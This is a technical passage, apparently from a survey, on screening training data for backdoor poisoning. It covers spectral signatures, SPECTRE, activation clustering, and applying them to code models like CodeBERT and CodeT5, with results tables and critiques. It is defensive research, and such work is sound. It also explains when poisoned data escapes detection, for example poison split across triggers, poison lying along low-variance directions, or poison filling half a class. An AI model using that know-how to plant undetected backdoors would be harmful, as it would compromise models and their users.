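Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the clean and poisoned examples separate. For a given e below one half, they call the two groups spectrally separable if there is a cut-off t for which the share of clean examples projecting further than t from the class average along v is less than e, and the share of poisoned examples projecting closer than t is also less than e.

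The lemma takes σ² as a limit on the variance of each group in every direction. The groups are separable if the squared distance between their means satisfies

|D|² ≥ 6σ²/e

At this distance, the poison adds so much variance that v must point largely along D, and at least two-thirds of the squared distance between the means remains after projecting onto v. The two means are then at least 2σ/√e apart along v. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, at most a fraction e of each group lies more than σ/√e from its own mean along v. A cut about halfway between the means therefore separates most of one group from most of the other.

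For e = 0.05 and σ² = 1, the lemma requires a squared distance of 120, or a distance of about 11. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the example above could separate almost perfectly at a distance of 6. Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution with finite variance, so its bound is loose for most of them. For the share of examples more than three standard deviations from the mean, its bound is 11%, compared with an actual share of 0.3% for a bell curve.

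The real birds didn't meet the condition either. With their top variance of 285 and a poison share of 1/11, the condition requires a squared distance of at least 18,800, about four times the actual 4,640. The test still found 493 of the 500 marked aeroplanes.

The lemma describes whole distributions, and a version for finite samples needs more examples than a class usually has. The number needed is proportional to d log(n)/e, where d is the length of the representation and n is the number of examples. With d = 4,096 and e = 0.05, d/e alone is about 82,000, but a CIFAR-10 class has about 5,000 images. The evidence that the method works therefore comes from the experiments, though the proof helps explain why it can.

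The factor of 1.5 is a practical compromise that the lemma doesn't justify either. Separability allows a fraction of the clean examples just under e to lie beyond the cut-off, so a defender who wanted the full guarantee would have to remove up to about twice as many examples as were poisoned.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested several pairs of source and target labels, using a single pixel, an X or an L as the mark and varying its position and colour. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images, equal to 5% or 10% of the target class. They took the representations from the second-to-last residual unit of a ResNet, a standard image network built from blocks called residual units.

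These are eight of the results:

| Target label | Poisoned images | Attack success before removal | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird (marked aeroplanes) | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird (marked aeroplanes) | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat (marked cars) | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat (marked cars) | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
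| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Frog | 500 | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Deer | 500 | 99.9% | 0 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

The last column shows how often a network trained on clean data gives marked images the target label. Each rate comes from 1,000 marked test images, so the difference between 2.0% and 1.2% is eight images, which could easily be chance.

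The full results cover 18 combinations of labels and marks. At 5%, the test removed 97.4% of all poisoned images, and at 10% it removed 99.8%. After cleaning, one of the attacks with the target "deer" still succeeded 2.6% of the time, against 1.1% for the clean network. That gap is slightly more than the one percentage point given as the maximum in the paper's introduction.

The test worked better when the network had learned the backdoor well. At 5%, twelve runs had an attack success rate above 95%, and the test left at most one poisoned image in each. The other six runs had rates below 90%, and the test left between 1 and 57. This fits the amplification explanation, because a network that has only partly learned the trigger separates the poisoned images less clearly.

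The variance formula suggests another reason why 57 aeroplanes remained. If 250 aeroplanes had the same displacement of 68 as the 500 did, they would add only about 210 to the variance, compared with a variance of 285 along the birds' own main direction. These values are close enough that v may have pointed partly along each direction.

The 57 images the test missed also seem to have been too few to keep the backdoor working. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that a similar single-pixel attack became ineffective at around 64 poisoned images.

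Hayase and colleagues also ran the spectral test and got less favourable results. It removed 94% of the poison when poison made up 10% of the target class, but failed when there were between about 64 and 256 poisoned images. In those cases it removed clean images instead, and the retrained network was more vulnerable than one trained without any screen. The test's success against 250 marked aeroplanes may therefore not extend to other small attacks.

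For VGG, another type of image network, Tran and colleagues report results only at 10% poisoning, because 5% often failed to install the backdoor. The test failed to remove 47 of 9,000 poisoned images across 18 runs, and 23 of those 47 were in the run with the grey pixel.

Tran and colleagues chose this layer using information a defender wouldn't have. They say that many of the later layers worked, and that they reported this one because using it removed the most poisoned images on average. They could make that comparison because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender has to choose a layer in advance, or plant some harmless poison of their own and see at which layer the test finds it.

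### Counting the clean images lost

The results list how many poisoned images remained but not how many clean ones the test removed. The removal rule supplies the missing number. If the defender correctly assumes 250 poisoned images, the test removes 375 images labelled "bird". Since 57 of the 250 remained, it removed 193 poisoned images, and the other 182 were real birds. For this class:

- recall = 193 / 250 ≈ 77%
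- precision = 193 / 375 ≈ 51%
- false-positive rate = 182 / 5,000 ≈ 3.6%

Even if the test had found every poisoned image, a third of the images it removed would have been clean.

The defender doesn't know that "bird" is the target, so the procedure also removes 375 images from each of the other nine classes, and all 3,375 of those are clean. The total loss is 3,557 clean images, or 7.1% of the clean dataset, and precision over the whole dataset falls to 5.1%. With 500 poisoned images, the same calculation gives a loss of 7,007 clean images, or 14%.

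If the experiments followed the published procedure, this did no visible harm to ordinary accuracy. With 250 poisoned images, the network scored 92.27% before the removal step and 92.64% after it. But the images removed from an unpoisoned class are the most extreme along its main natural direction of variation. If a few unusual examples matter, such as scans of a rare condition, the test could remove many of them with little effect on average accuracy.

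Reviewing the flagged images would avoid most of this loss. At five seconds per image, one person could check all 3,750 in a little over five hours. Mislabelled aeroplanes would be obvious, since they would make up half of the images flagged as "bird".

### The "pets" experiment

The derivation applies to any subgroup. If 5% of the photographs labelled "bird" showed penguins, and the network represented penguins very differently from other birds, those photographs would add variance in the same way as poisoned examples.

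Tran and colleagues tested a related situation by merging the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10 into a class called "pets" and planting marked cars with that label. In all eight runs (four attacks, each at 5% and 10% poisoning), the test removed every poisoned image, and attack success after retraining was at most 0.3%. When they instead labelled marked pets as cars, zero to six poisoned images remained.

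The test can therefore cope with a class that contains two kinds of animal. However, cats and dogs are fairly similar, and training a network to label both as "pets" does little to separate their representations. The test would have more difficulty with a small, natural and very distinctive subgroup.

A reviewer of Tran and colleagues' paper made much the same objection. After reading their reply, the reviewer still wanted tests with harmless outliers and with classes made up of clearly separate groups. The reviewer also noted that the experiments included no attacker trying to evade the test.

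### When poison fills half the class

The test assumes that most examples with each label are clean. Tamang ran it on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network and a white square as the trigger, and poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the whole dataset. All the poisoned images got the same label, so their share of the target class was much higher:

| Share of the whole dataset | Share of the target class | AUROC | Highest possible AUROC |
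|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.78 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image ranks above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At 10%, the attack succeeded on 97.2% of triggered images while the test was close to useless.

Tamang says the collapse of the spectral score is unexplained, but it may follow from the derivation above. When half the class is poison, the class average is halfway between the two groups. With a displacement of 6, the clean examples are centred at −3 and the poisoned ones at 3, and squaring makes their scores equal. The variance signal is at its strongest here, at 0.25 × 36 = 9, so the test can find the right direction and still be unable to tell the groups apart. A defender who plots the projections before squaring them might see two humps.

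The drop between 1% and 5% comes mostly from how Tamang ranks the scores. It replaces each score with its rank within its class, so a tenth of every class is in the top tenth, including the nine classes without poison. The last column, calculated from the class sizes, shows the values that perfect separation within the target class would give. The test's 0.811 at 5% was therefore closer to the maximum than it looks, but its result at 10% was far below the maximum.

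### Guessing the poison share

The removal budget depends on the number of poisoned images, which the defender doesn't know. If there are 250 and the defender assumes 100, the test removes 150 images and leaves at least 100 poisoned ones. Those could be enough for an attack to work, because Hayase and colleagues measured a 63% success rate for a single-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images. If the defender assumes 1,000, the test removes 1,500 images from every class, about 30% of the dataset.

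A ready-made implementation also needs a guess at the poison share. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing model security, the *art.defences.detector.poison* module defaults to an expected share of 33% and the usual multiplier of 1.5. Their product is 49.5%, so a user who kept the defaults could lose about half of each class, and most of the removed examples would be clean if the real share is 5%. It would be safer to inspect the highest-scoring examples in order and stop when they no longer look suspicious, though this works only if a person can recognise the poison.

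### Labels, training and the shape of the poison

The test also needs labels, because it compares each example with others that have the same label. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same label-by-label procedure to models trained on program code. Plain web text has no such labels, so the defender would have to pool all the data into one group, and the top direction could then reflect differences between ordinary topics instead of the poison.

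The test works only if the extra network learns the backdoor. A short trial run on part of the data would take less compute, but that part might contain too little poison for the trigger to affect the representations. The final run on the full dataset could then learn a backdoor that the test missed.

Finally, the poisoned examples need to differ from the clean ones in a common direction, and the data must vary more along that direction than along any other. In 2018, Tran and colleagues described spectral signatures as a property of all known backdoor attacks, but this no longer holds. When Hayase and colleagues split the poison between two marks, most of it evaded the test even at 10% of the target class. Hayase and colleagues' own method first whitens the data, rescaling it so that the clean part varies equally in every direction.

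## When poison hides from the main direction of variance

The spectral test scores examples along the direction in which their class varies most. Poison adds variance along its own direction, but clean photographs also differ in pose, lighting and background, and one of those differences may add more. The test then flags images with unusual backgrounds, for example, and misses the poison. Hayase and colleagues found that this was common and made the test fail under most of the attacks they tried.

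### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each representation has two numbers. Among the clean examples, the first has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. Poison makes up 5% of the class, has the same spread, and is centered 6 units away along the second axis.

As in the previous section's example, the poison adds 1.71 to the variance along the second axis, which rises to 2.71. The variance along the first axis is still 9, so the test uses the first axis. Clean and poisoned examples have the same distribution there, so the scores can't separate them. In a class of 5,000 with 250 poisoned examples, removing 375 examples by score would catch about 19 poisoned ones, as many as removing 375 at random. The second axis would become the top direction only if the displacement were about 13 instead of 6, or if poison made up a third of the class.

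Whitening corrects this by rescaling the data so that its clean part has equal variance in every direction. If μ is the clean average and Σ the clean covariance matrix, each representation x becomes

Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

In this example, that means dividing the first number by 3 and leaving the scale of the second alone.

| Data | Variance on the first axis | Variance on the second axis | Axis the test uses |
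|---|---|---|---|
| Whole class, unscaled | 9 | 2.71 | First |
| Whole class, whitened by the clean covariance | 1 | 2.71 | Second |
| Whole class, whitened by its own covariance | 1 | 1 | Neither stands out |

After whitening by the clean covariance, the test looks along the second axis, and the same budget catches nearly all 250 poisoned examples.

As the last row shows, whitening by the covariance of the whole class cancels the signal, because that covariance includes the variance that the poison added. The defender therefore has to estimate the covariance of the clean examples without knowing which examples are clean.

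### The steps of SPECTRE

SPECTRE, Hayase and colleagues' method, estimates that covariance from the contaminated data. It starts like the spectral test, with a network trained on the suspect dataset and a representation of every example. The rest has five steps:

1. Identify the target label, and work only on examples with that label.
2. Reduce each representation to k numbers by projecting it on the class's top k singular directions.
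3. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean examples with a robust method, one that a small share of bad data can't distort much.
4. Whiten all the examples with these estimates.
5. Give each example a quantum entropy score, and remove 1.5 times as many examples as the defender assumes are poisoned.

The second step projects the data onto k directions because a class has too few images for the third step to estimate the full covariance matrix robustly. For a 4,096-number representation, that matrix has about 8.4 million separate entries, and a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 images. No single k suits every attack. If k is too small, the projection may discard the direction that separates the poison. If k is too large, the projection includes directions along which the clean data has many extreme values, which distort the robust estimate. For one clean-label attack, k had to be 55 or less,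 and for a pixel attack with 31 poisoned images it had to be at least 85.

SPECTRE therefore tries a range of values for k. For each one, it removes the suspects, recalculates the covariance from the remaining examples, whitens the whole class with it, and averages the scores. If the removed examples were poison, the new covariance excludes them, so their scores are very high and raise the average. SPECTRE keeps the k with the highest average. Across the experiments, this removed 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case. A fixed k of 20 removed 76.5% on average and none in the worst case.

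The first step uses the same average, comparing it across labels as well as values of k. It picked the right label in every experiment where the attack succeeded more than a third of the time. Only one class loses examples, so the procedure keeps much more of the clean data. With 250 poisoned images, a perfect run would remove 125 clean ones, compared with the 3,557 that the label-by-label spectral test removed in the previous section. But some label always has the highest average, so the procedure also removes examples from a dataset with no poison. If an attacker used two target labels, a single run would clean only one of them.

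The robust estimate comes from earlier work by Diakonikolas and colleagues. The method computes the ordinary covariance, then checks whether any quadratic function of the data varies more than it would under a normal distribution with that covariance. If one does, the examples with the most extreme values of that function are probably responsible, so the method removes them and starts again. It stops when no quadratic function varies more than expected. A similar loop then estimates the mean.

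This step matters most when there is little poison. With 125 poisoned images and a one-pixel mark, SPECTRE removed 124 of them. Whitening with the ordinary covariance removed 51, and skipping whitening removed none.

### Quantum entropy scores

After whitening, a defender could score each example by its squared length, which counts every direction equally, or by its squared projection on the top direction. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) proposed a compromise in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. The method's name comes from a quantum physics formula that measures how evenly weight is spread over directions, but the calculation is ordinary linear algebra.

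The score is a weighted average of an example's squared coordinates along the principal directions of the whitened data. In SPECTRE's version, a direction with variance λ gets a weight proportional to

exp(α(λ − 1) / (λmax − 1))

where λmax is the largest variance. With α = 0, all the weights are equal and the score is the squared length divided by k. As α grows, the top direction takes over until the score is just the projection. SPECTRE uses α = 4, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with a variance of 1. If k is 50 and only one direction has extra variance, that direction gets 2% of the total weight at α = 0 and 53% at α = 4.

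Length alone fails to reveal poison when the signal is confined to a few directions, because the other directions add noise. Suppose clean examples follow a standard normal distribution in 50 dimensions. Their squared length averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Shifting an example by 4 along one direction adds 16 to its squared length on average, and many clean examples are that long by chance. Measured along that direction alone, the same shift is four standard deviations.

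Projection alone fails when the poisoned examples also differ a lot among themselves, because the top direction may then partly follow those differences instead of the gap between poisoned and clean data. In one experiment with 500 poisoned images, the top direction was 36 degrees away from the line joining the poisoned and clean averages, and the projection missed 118 of the poisoned images. Dong and colleagues describe a related case, in which outliers of several kinds lie in different directions and a single projection misses most kinds.

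Hayase and colleagues counted the poisoned images left after removal for five values of α. The second and third attacks split the poisoned images between two or three marks.

| Attack | Poisoned images | α = 0 (length) | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = ∞ (projection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 500 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two marks | 250 | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three marks | 62 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

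A defender couldn't make this table without knowing which images are poisoned, but α = 2 and α = 8 work nearly as well as α = 4, so α doesn't need to be chosen precisely. The exact counts are less reliable, since in the paper's main results the two-mark attack left 13 images at α = 4 instead of 30.

### Results on CIFAR-10

In their main experiments, Hayase and colleagues used "deer" as the target label. For the first two kinds of poison below, they marked pictures of trucks with either a single pixel or a faint wave pattern over the whole picture, then labelled them as deer. For the clean-label poison, they used pictures of real deer, made them harder to recognise with small changes to the pixels or with a generative network, and added a patch in each corner as the trigger.

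| Poison | Poisoned images | Attack success without a screen | Removed by the spectral test | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 250 | 89% | 103 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 0 | 122 |
| One pixel | 62 | 33% | 0 | 59 |
| Wave pattern | 250 | 96% | 2 | 249 |
| Wave pattern | 125 | 91% | 0 | 123 |
| Wave pattern | 62 | 74% | 0 | 62 |
| Clean-label, small pixel changes | 250 | 93% | 250 | 250 |
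| Clean-label, small pixel changes | 125 | 84% | 1 | 125 |
| Clean-label, small pixel changes | 62 | 86% | 0 | 62 |
| Clean-label, generative network | 250 | 58% | 47 | 250 |
| Clean-label, generative network | 125 | 68% | 28 | 125 |
| Clean-label, generative network | 62 | 26% | 0 | 62 |

The spectral test usually failed in this range, roughly 64 to 256 images. After SPECTRE and retraining, the pixel and wave attacks in the table succeeded at most 0.1% of the time. Hayase and colleagues didn't retrain networks for the clean-label attacks, but SPECTRE left no poison in those six cases.

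Even with 500 images poisoned by the wave pattern, the spectral test removed only 19 of them, while SPECTRE removed 493. A defender therefore can't assume that a large attack will show up in the main direction of variance.

The earlier finding that a failed spectral test left the network more vulnerable is uncertain. With 125 one-pixel images, attack success rose from 63% to 83%, but removing fewer than 200 clean deer images is unlikely to explain a 20-point rise. Each figure comes from one training run, so the original 63% may have been low by chance.

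Hayase and colleagues claim in their abstract that SPECTRE completely removes the backdoor, but their appendix reports weaker results for some of nine other pairs of labels. With one mark and 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE still removed at least 118 in every pair. With three marks, it removed fewer than half of the 125 in five of the nine pairs. When the poison was dogs labelled as cats, it found only one image, and the attack succeeded 67% of the time after retraining. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had merged its representations of the clean and poisoned images before the layer they examined, in which case whitening, which can amplify small differences, would have had none to amplify.

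*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on training sets condensed into a small number of synthetic images. SPECTRE detected the poison in some cases on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, but couldn't separate poison from clean data on CIFAR-10, even though the test examined only the target class.

### Sample size, shape and the assumed share

The guarantee for the robust estimate requires a number of examples proportional to k²/e², where e is the poison share of the class. For k = 50 and e = 0.05, that ratio is a million, 200 times the size of a CIFAR-10 class, and the full requirement also has constant and logarithmic factors. The evidence for SPECTRE therefore comes from experiments, as it does for the spectral test. Using SPECTRE is riskier still on classes with only a few hundred examples.

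The guarantee also assumes that the clean data is Gaussian, meaning bell-shaped in every direction. Real classes often have more extreme examples than a Gaussian would, and the estimator may discard some of them as contamination. If it does, it underestimates the clean variance, and whitening then stretches the data too far, making ordinary examples look like outliers.

Finally, the defender has to supply an estimate of the share of examples that are poisoned. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, count this among the often unrealistic assumptions behind screening methods. Hayase and colleagues found that the number of examples removed wasn't critical, because SPECTRE had removed most of the poison by the time it had removed as many examples as were poisoned. But that test varied only the number removed,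 and SPECTRE's robust estimator also takes the assumed share as an input.

### Activation clustering

Activation clustering looks for two groups within a class instead of one direction. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a network labels a marked stop sign "speed limit" for different reasons than it labels a real speed limit sign, and that its activations should differ accordingly. The method works as follows:

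1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the last hidden layer's activations for every example.
2. Separate the examples by label.
3. Reduce each representation to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent components.
4. Divide each class into two groups with k-means, which repeatedly assigns every example to the nearer of two centres and moves each centre to the average of its group.
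5. Decide whether either group is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two groups whether or not there is any poison. Chen and colleagues offer three criteria.

Cluster size takes the least computation to check. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, and the most uneven split was 70/30. Poisoned classes split close to their true proportions of clean and poisoned examples. But clean and poisoned classes can have nearly identical splits. In a traffic sign class with 30% poison, the smaller group held 29% of the examples, and in two clean classes of handwritten digits it held 30%.

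The silhouette score measures how distinct the two groups are. For each example, it is the average distance to the other group minus the average distance to the example's own group, divided by the larger of the two distances. The average over a class is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for an arbitrary split. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. In the ten classes they tabulate, a threshold of 0.12 would have flagged eight of the poisoned versions and none of the clean ones, though that threshold is chosen with hindsight.

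The third criterion worked best but requires another training run. The defender trains a network without the suspect group and then uses it to classify that group. The network mostly assigns mislabelled poison to its original class, such as "stop sign", and clean examples to their stated label. Clean-label poison would probably pass, because its stated label is correct.

With 10% of each class poisoned, the clustering separated clean from poisoned handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% when applied to the raw pixels. It made no errors on traffic signs or film reviews. But poison made up 10% to 33% of the target class in these tests.

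The method can fail for the same reason as the spectral test. K-means minimises the average squared distance from each example to its group's centre. In the two-dimensional example, separating the poison would reduce that average by 1.71, but cutting the class in half across the first axis would reduce it by (2/π) × 9, or about 5.7. K-means would therefore halve the class, each half would be about 5% poison, and the class would pass the size criterion as clean.

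Rare poison makes this more likely, and Guo and colleagues note that k-means handles groups of very unequal size badly. Hayase and colleagues ran activation clustering and supplied the answer to its last step, identifying the group with the larger share of poison. The method still removed only 54 of 250 images with a one-pixel mark, 11 when there were 125, and 2 when there were 62. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) cites this kind of attack as a case where clean and poisoned representations don't separate well. SPECTRE's results suggest that they often do separate, but along directions with too little variance to influence k-means.

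A more visible trigger makes poison easier to detect. When the trigger was a white square, Tamang found 92% of the poison when it made up 9% of the target class. When poison made up half the class, the method flagged nothing, probably because Tamang's version ignores any group larger than 35% of its class.

Natural subgroups within a class can cause the opposite error, where clean data is flagged as poison. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with three other digits, and the clustering was still 99.9% accurate. As with the merged "pets" class, training did not require the network to distinguish the merged digits. But in two of Tamang's five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, the method flagged 1,731 and 1,499 clean images. It flagged nothing in the other three. Tamang suggests that visual subclasses may be the cause. Each figure could be the smaller group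 in a single class of 5,000 images, since both are within the 35% limit of 1,750.

Guo and colleagues use a different clustering method, DBSCAN, which groups examples in densely populated regions and determines the number of groups from the data. It works better when groups differ in size, but it also splits clean classes into several groups, so each group needs a further test. For this test, they subtract the average representation of a few trusted examples from the group's average, then add the difference to the representations of clean examples from other classes. If the model then gives most of these examples the suspect group's label, they treat the group as poisoned.

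### When the flagged group is genuine

All of these tests can flag valid but rare examples, such as the few deer with antlers in a class of mostly antlerless deer. SPECTRE may be more prone to this error than the spectral test, because its robust estimator can leave a small natural subgroup out of the "clean" covariance, and whitening then makes that subgroup stand out more.

Even a test of the group's effect on the model isn't decisive. Khaddaj and colleagues cite a finding that adding antlers to other CIFAR-10 images makes models more likely to answer "deer". They also note that many features a model needs to generalise occur in only a few examples, so automatic removal can harm the model more than the number of deleted images suggests.

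A reviewer should compare the flagged group as a whole with a random sample from the rest of its class. Chen and colleagues make this easier by averaging the images in each group or listing the main topics of its texts. In their film-review test, the summary of the 479 poisoned "negative" reviews contained the trigger along with words such as "good" and "fun".

| Question for the reviewer | Answer that suggests poison | Answer that suggests a rare subgroup |
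|---|---|---|
| Do the labels fit the content? | Many are wrong in the same way | They are correct, though clean-label poison also passes |
| What do the examples share that the rest of the class lacks? | A detail unrelated to the label, such as one pixel or phrase | A recognisable kind of animal, object or topic |
| Where did they come from? | One new contributor, or a short period | Several independent sources over time |
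| Does adding the shared detail to other examples change the model's answer? | Yes, nearly always to the same label | Rarely, although antlers and other strong natural features can do it |

If the answers conflict, the defender can hold the group back and train one network with it and one without. To compare the networks, the defender needs separate test examples of the subgroup, because a model that no longer recognises antlered deer may lose almost no average accuracy.

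## Applying outlier tests to code, text and image-caption data

The outlier tests in the last two sections compare each example with others with the same label. Data for a model that summarises code has no such groups, because nearly every function has its own summary. Captioned photographs and questions with written answers have the same problem. The defender has to decide which examples to compare, which vectors to compare them by, how many directions to score and how many examples to remove.

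### Grouping examples without classes

*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) adapted the spectral test to models that predict a function's name from its code, treating the whole dataset as one group.

Pooling makes the poison harder to see because it lowers the poison's share of the group. For Tran and colleagues' 250 marked aeroplanes, the share falls from 4.8% to 0.5%. If the displacement stays the same, the poison then adds about a ninth as much variance.

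A defender can sometimes find a better way to group the examples, such as by source, programming language or type of request. This helps if the poison is concentrated in one group. A defender can also group examples with identical outputs. If a hundred unrelated functions have the same summary, a simple count will find them without an outlier test.

### Choosing a layer

The triggers in the code experiments are mostly dead code, meaning lines that never run or have no effect. A fixed trigger is the same piece of dead code every time, while a grammatical trigger is a random variation on a pattern. A compiler can delete dead code only where it can prove that the code does nothing.

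Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi scored 10,000 functions, 5% of them poisoned with a fixed trigger, using several kinds of vector. The encoder's output worked well for a network that reads code as a sequence of tokens. The encoder turns the input into vectors, which a decoder then uses to write the answer. Word counts for each function didn't separate the poison from clean code, and neither did the vectors that the network assigns to individual tokens before processing them together.

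The outlier test failed when it used the encoder output of code2seq, a network that reads code as a set of paths through its syntax tree. This output is the average over all the paths, which probably dilutes the trigger. If dead code affected 5 of 200 paths, for example, the overall average would move by only a fortieth of the average change in those 5 paths.

For code2seq, the outlier test worked on context vectors. The decoder computes a context vector before writing each word, by taking a weighted average of the encoder's vectors with the largest weights on the parts of the input that matter most for that word. A model with a backdoor has to give the trigger a lot of weight when it writes the attacker's output, so the trigger is less diluted. Each function has one context vector per output word, and Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used the highest score among them as the function's score.

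### Scoring more than one direction

They also found that the top direction alone was not enough for code, so they scored examples along the top k directions. The simplest such score is the sum of an example's squared projections onto those k directions.

The best k depends on how much poison there is. Suppose the clean data has a variance of 3 in nine directions and at most 1 in all the others, and the poison is 6 units away along one of the others. At a poison share of 1%, the variance along that direction rises from 1 to about 1.36, which is the tenth largest. A test with k = 1 doesn't use that direction. With k = 10, the clean scores average 28 with a standard deviation of about 13, and the poisoned examples score about 35 higher on average. Removing the top 10% would then remove most of the poison.

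At a poison share of 10%, the variance along the poison's direction is 4.24, the largest of any direction. That direction alone is now enough, and the other nine only add noise.

### Results for 252 combinations

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, by Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), is the most thorough test of these choices. It used Python functions with written summaries, and every poisoned function had the same summary, which described the function as loading safely from disk. It tested fixed, grammatical and adaptive triggers, the last of which rename variables according to the surrounding code. The poison made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the whole dataset. Without a screen, the attack success rate was 100% for all nine combinations of trigger and share.

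For each of the nine, Le and colleagues tried 28 settings of the spectral test, making 252 combinations. They varied the language model for code that supplied the representations (CodeBERT or CodeT5), the value of k (1, 2, 3, 10, 15, 20 or 50) and the share of the data removed (10% or 15%). Retraining and testing all the models took 1,260 hours on A100 graphics processors.

They compared the best result with the settings that most earlier studies of code models had used, namely k = 10 and a removal budget of 1.5 times the poison share:

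| Trigger | Poison share of the whole dataset | Attack success, usual settings | Attack success, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

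Le and colleagues call the usual settings suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios, but the table shows a lower attack success rate with other settings in only five. In the sixth, the adaptive trigger at 1%, both rates are 0%. The average improvement they report, 41.67 percentage points, includes this tie. Without it, the average is 50 points.

A defender shouldn't expect these improvements. Le and colleagues picked the best of 28 settings by retraining a model for each and measuring how often the attack still worked, which requires knowing the trigger. Some of the gain may also come from deleting more data. At a 5% poisoning rate, the usual rule removes 7.5% of the examples, while all 28 settings remove at least 10%.

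The rates also seem to come from few test examples. Rates of 98.25% and 28.07% match 56 and 16 functions out of 57, and 4.29% matches 3 out of 70. The test data had the same poison share as the training data, so the rates at 1% poison may each come from only about a dozen triggered functions.

### What each setting contributed

The number of directions mattered most when poison was rare. These are the average attack success rates after screening:

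| Poison share of the whole dataset | k = 1, 2 or 3 | k = 10, 15, 20 or 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

This fits the example above, where rare poison is visible only along a minor direction. The small advantage of fewer directions at 5% and 10% could be chance, because the margins of error at those shares are 6 to 12 points. More importantly, neither group of settings stopped most attacks at those shares.

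Removing 15% of the data left an average attack success rate of 67%, compared with 78% after removing 10%. Removing 15% hardly affected the quality of the summaries, but it wastes clean data when poison is rare. If 1% of the functions are poisoned, at least 14 of every 15 removed are clean.

CodeBERT's representations gave lower attack success for fixed and grammatical triggers, and CodeT5's did so for adaptive triggers, though the margins of error for the adaptive trigger were over 20 points. These figures can't cover all 252 runs, because they average 89%, while the figures for the two removal budgets average 73%.

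The test missed longer poisoned functions with CodeBERT and shorter ones with CodeT5. With the adaptive trigger at a 10% share, the functions it missed using CodeBERT averaged 118 tokens, compared with 91 for those it caught. Using CodeT5, the missed functions averaged 41 tokens, compared with 120 for those it caught. The score seems to depend partly on function length, which is unrelated to poisoning. It may be worth scoring the data with both encoders and reviewing every function the test flags with either one.

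The best k depends on the poison share, so Le and colleagues suggest checking whether the share is high by testing the model on a held-out part of the suspect dataset and comparing its score with published results. They measured summary quality with BLEU, which scores how closely a text matches a reference text from 0 to 100. The clean model scored 17.69. With 10% poison in both the training and test data, the score rose to about 26.

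That is almost exactly the score to expect if the model reproduces the attacker's sentence perfectly for a tenth of the test functions and does as well as before on the rest, since 0.9 × 17.69 + 0.1 × 100 is 25.9. For a share of 1%, the same calculation gives 18.5, and the measured scores ranged from 17.40 to 19.50, so a defender couldn't tell such a small share from ordinary variation. The method also depends on the attacker's output being easy to reproduce word for word, and counting repeated summaries would find such output sooner.

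### Recall and the purity of the remaining data

Retraining a model for every setting takes a lot of compute, so researchers often compare settings by recall. Le and colleagues checked how well recall predicts the attack success rate after retraining. They used Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two quantities rank the same cases, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means identical rankings.

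Across all settings, recall had a correlation of only 0.311 with protection from the attack. Negative predictive value, the share of the remaining examples that are clean, had a correlation of 0.761. What the paper calls the false-positive rate is actually the share of flagged examples that are clean, or 1 minus precision, and it had a correlation of 0.169.

Recall does badly partly because it ignores how much poison there was to begin with. If e is the poison share, R the recall and b the share of the data removed, the purity of the remaining data is

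1 − e(1 − R) / (1 − b)

If an outlier test with 50% recall removes a tenth of the data, the remaining data is 99.4% clean when the original poison share was 1%, but only 94.4% clean when it was 10%. A model trained on the cleaner data is likely to be safer, although recall is the same in both cases.

This doesn't make purity a better guide than recall for a single dataset, because the formula ranks settings in the same order as recall when e and b are fixed. Yet among runs that all had a 5% poison share, the paper reports a correlation of −0.045 for recall and 0.569 for purity. The difference between removal budgets of 10% and 15% is too small to explain this gap. Perhaps the real number of poisoned functions varied between triggers.

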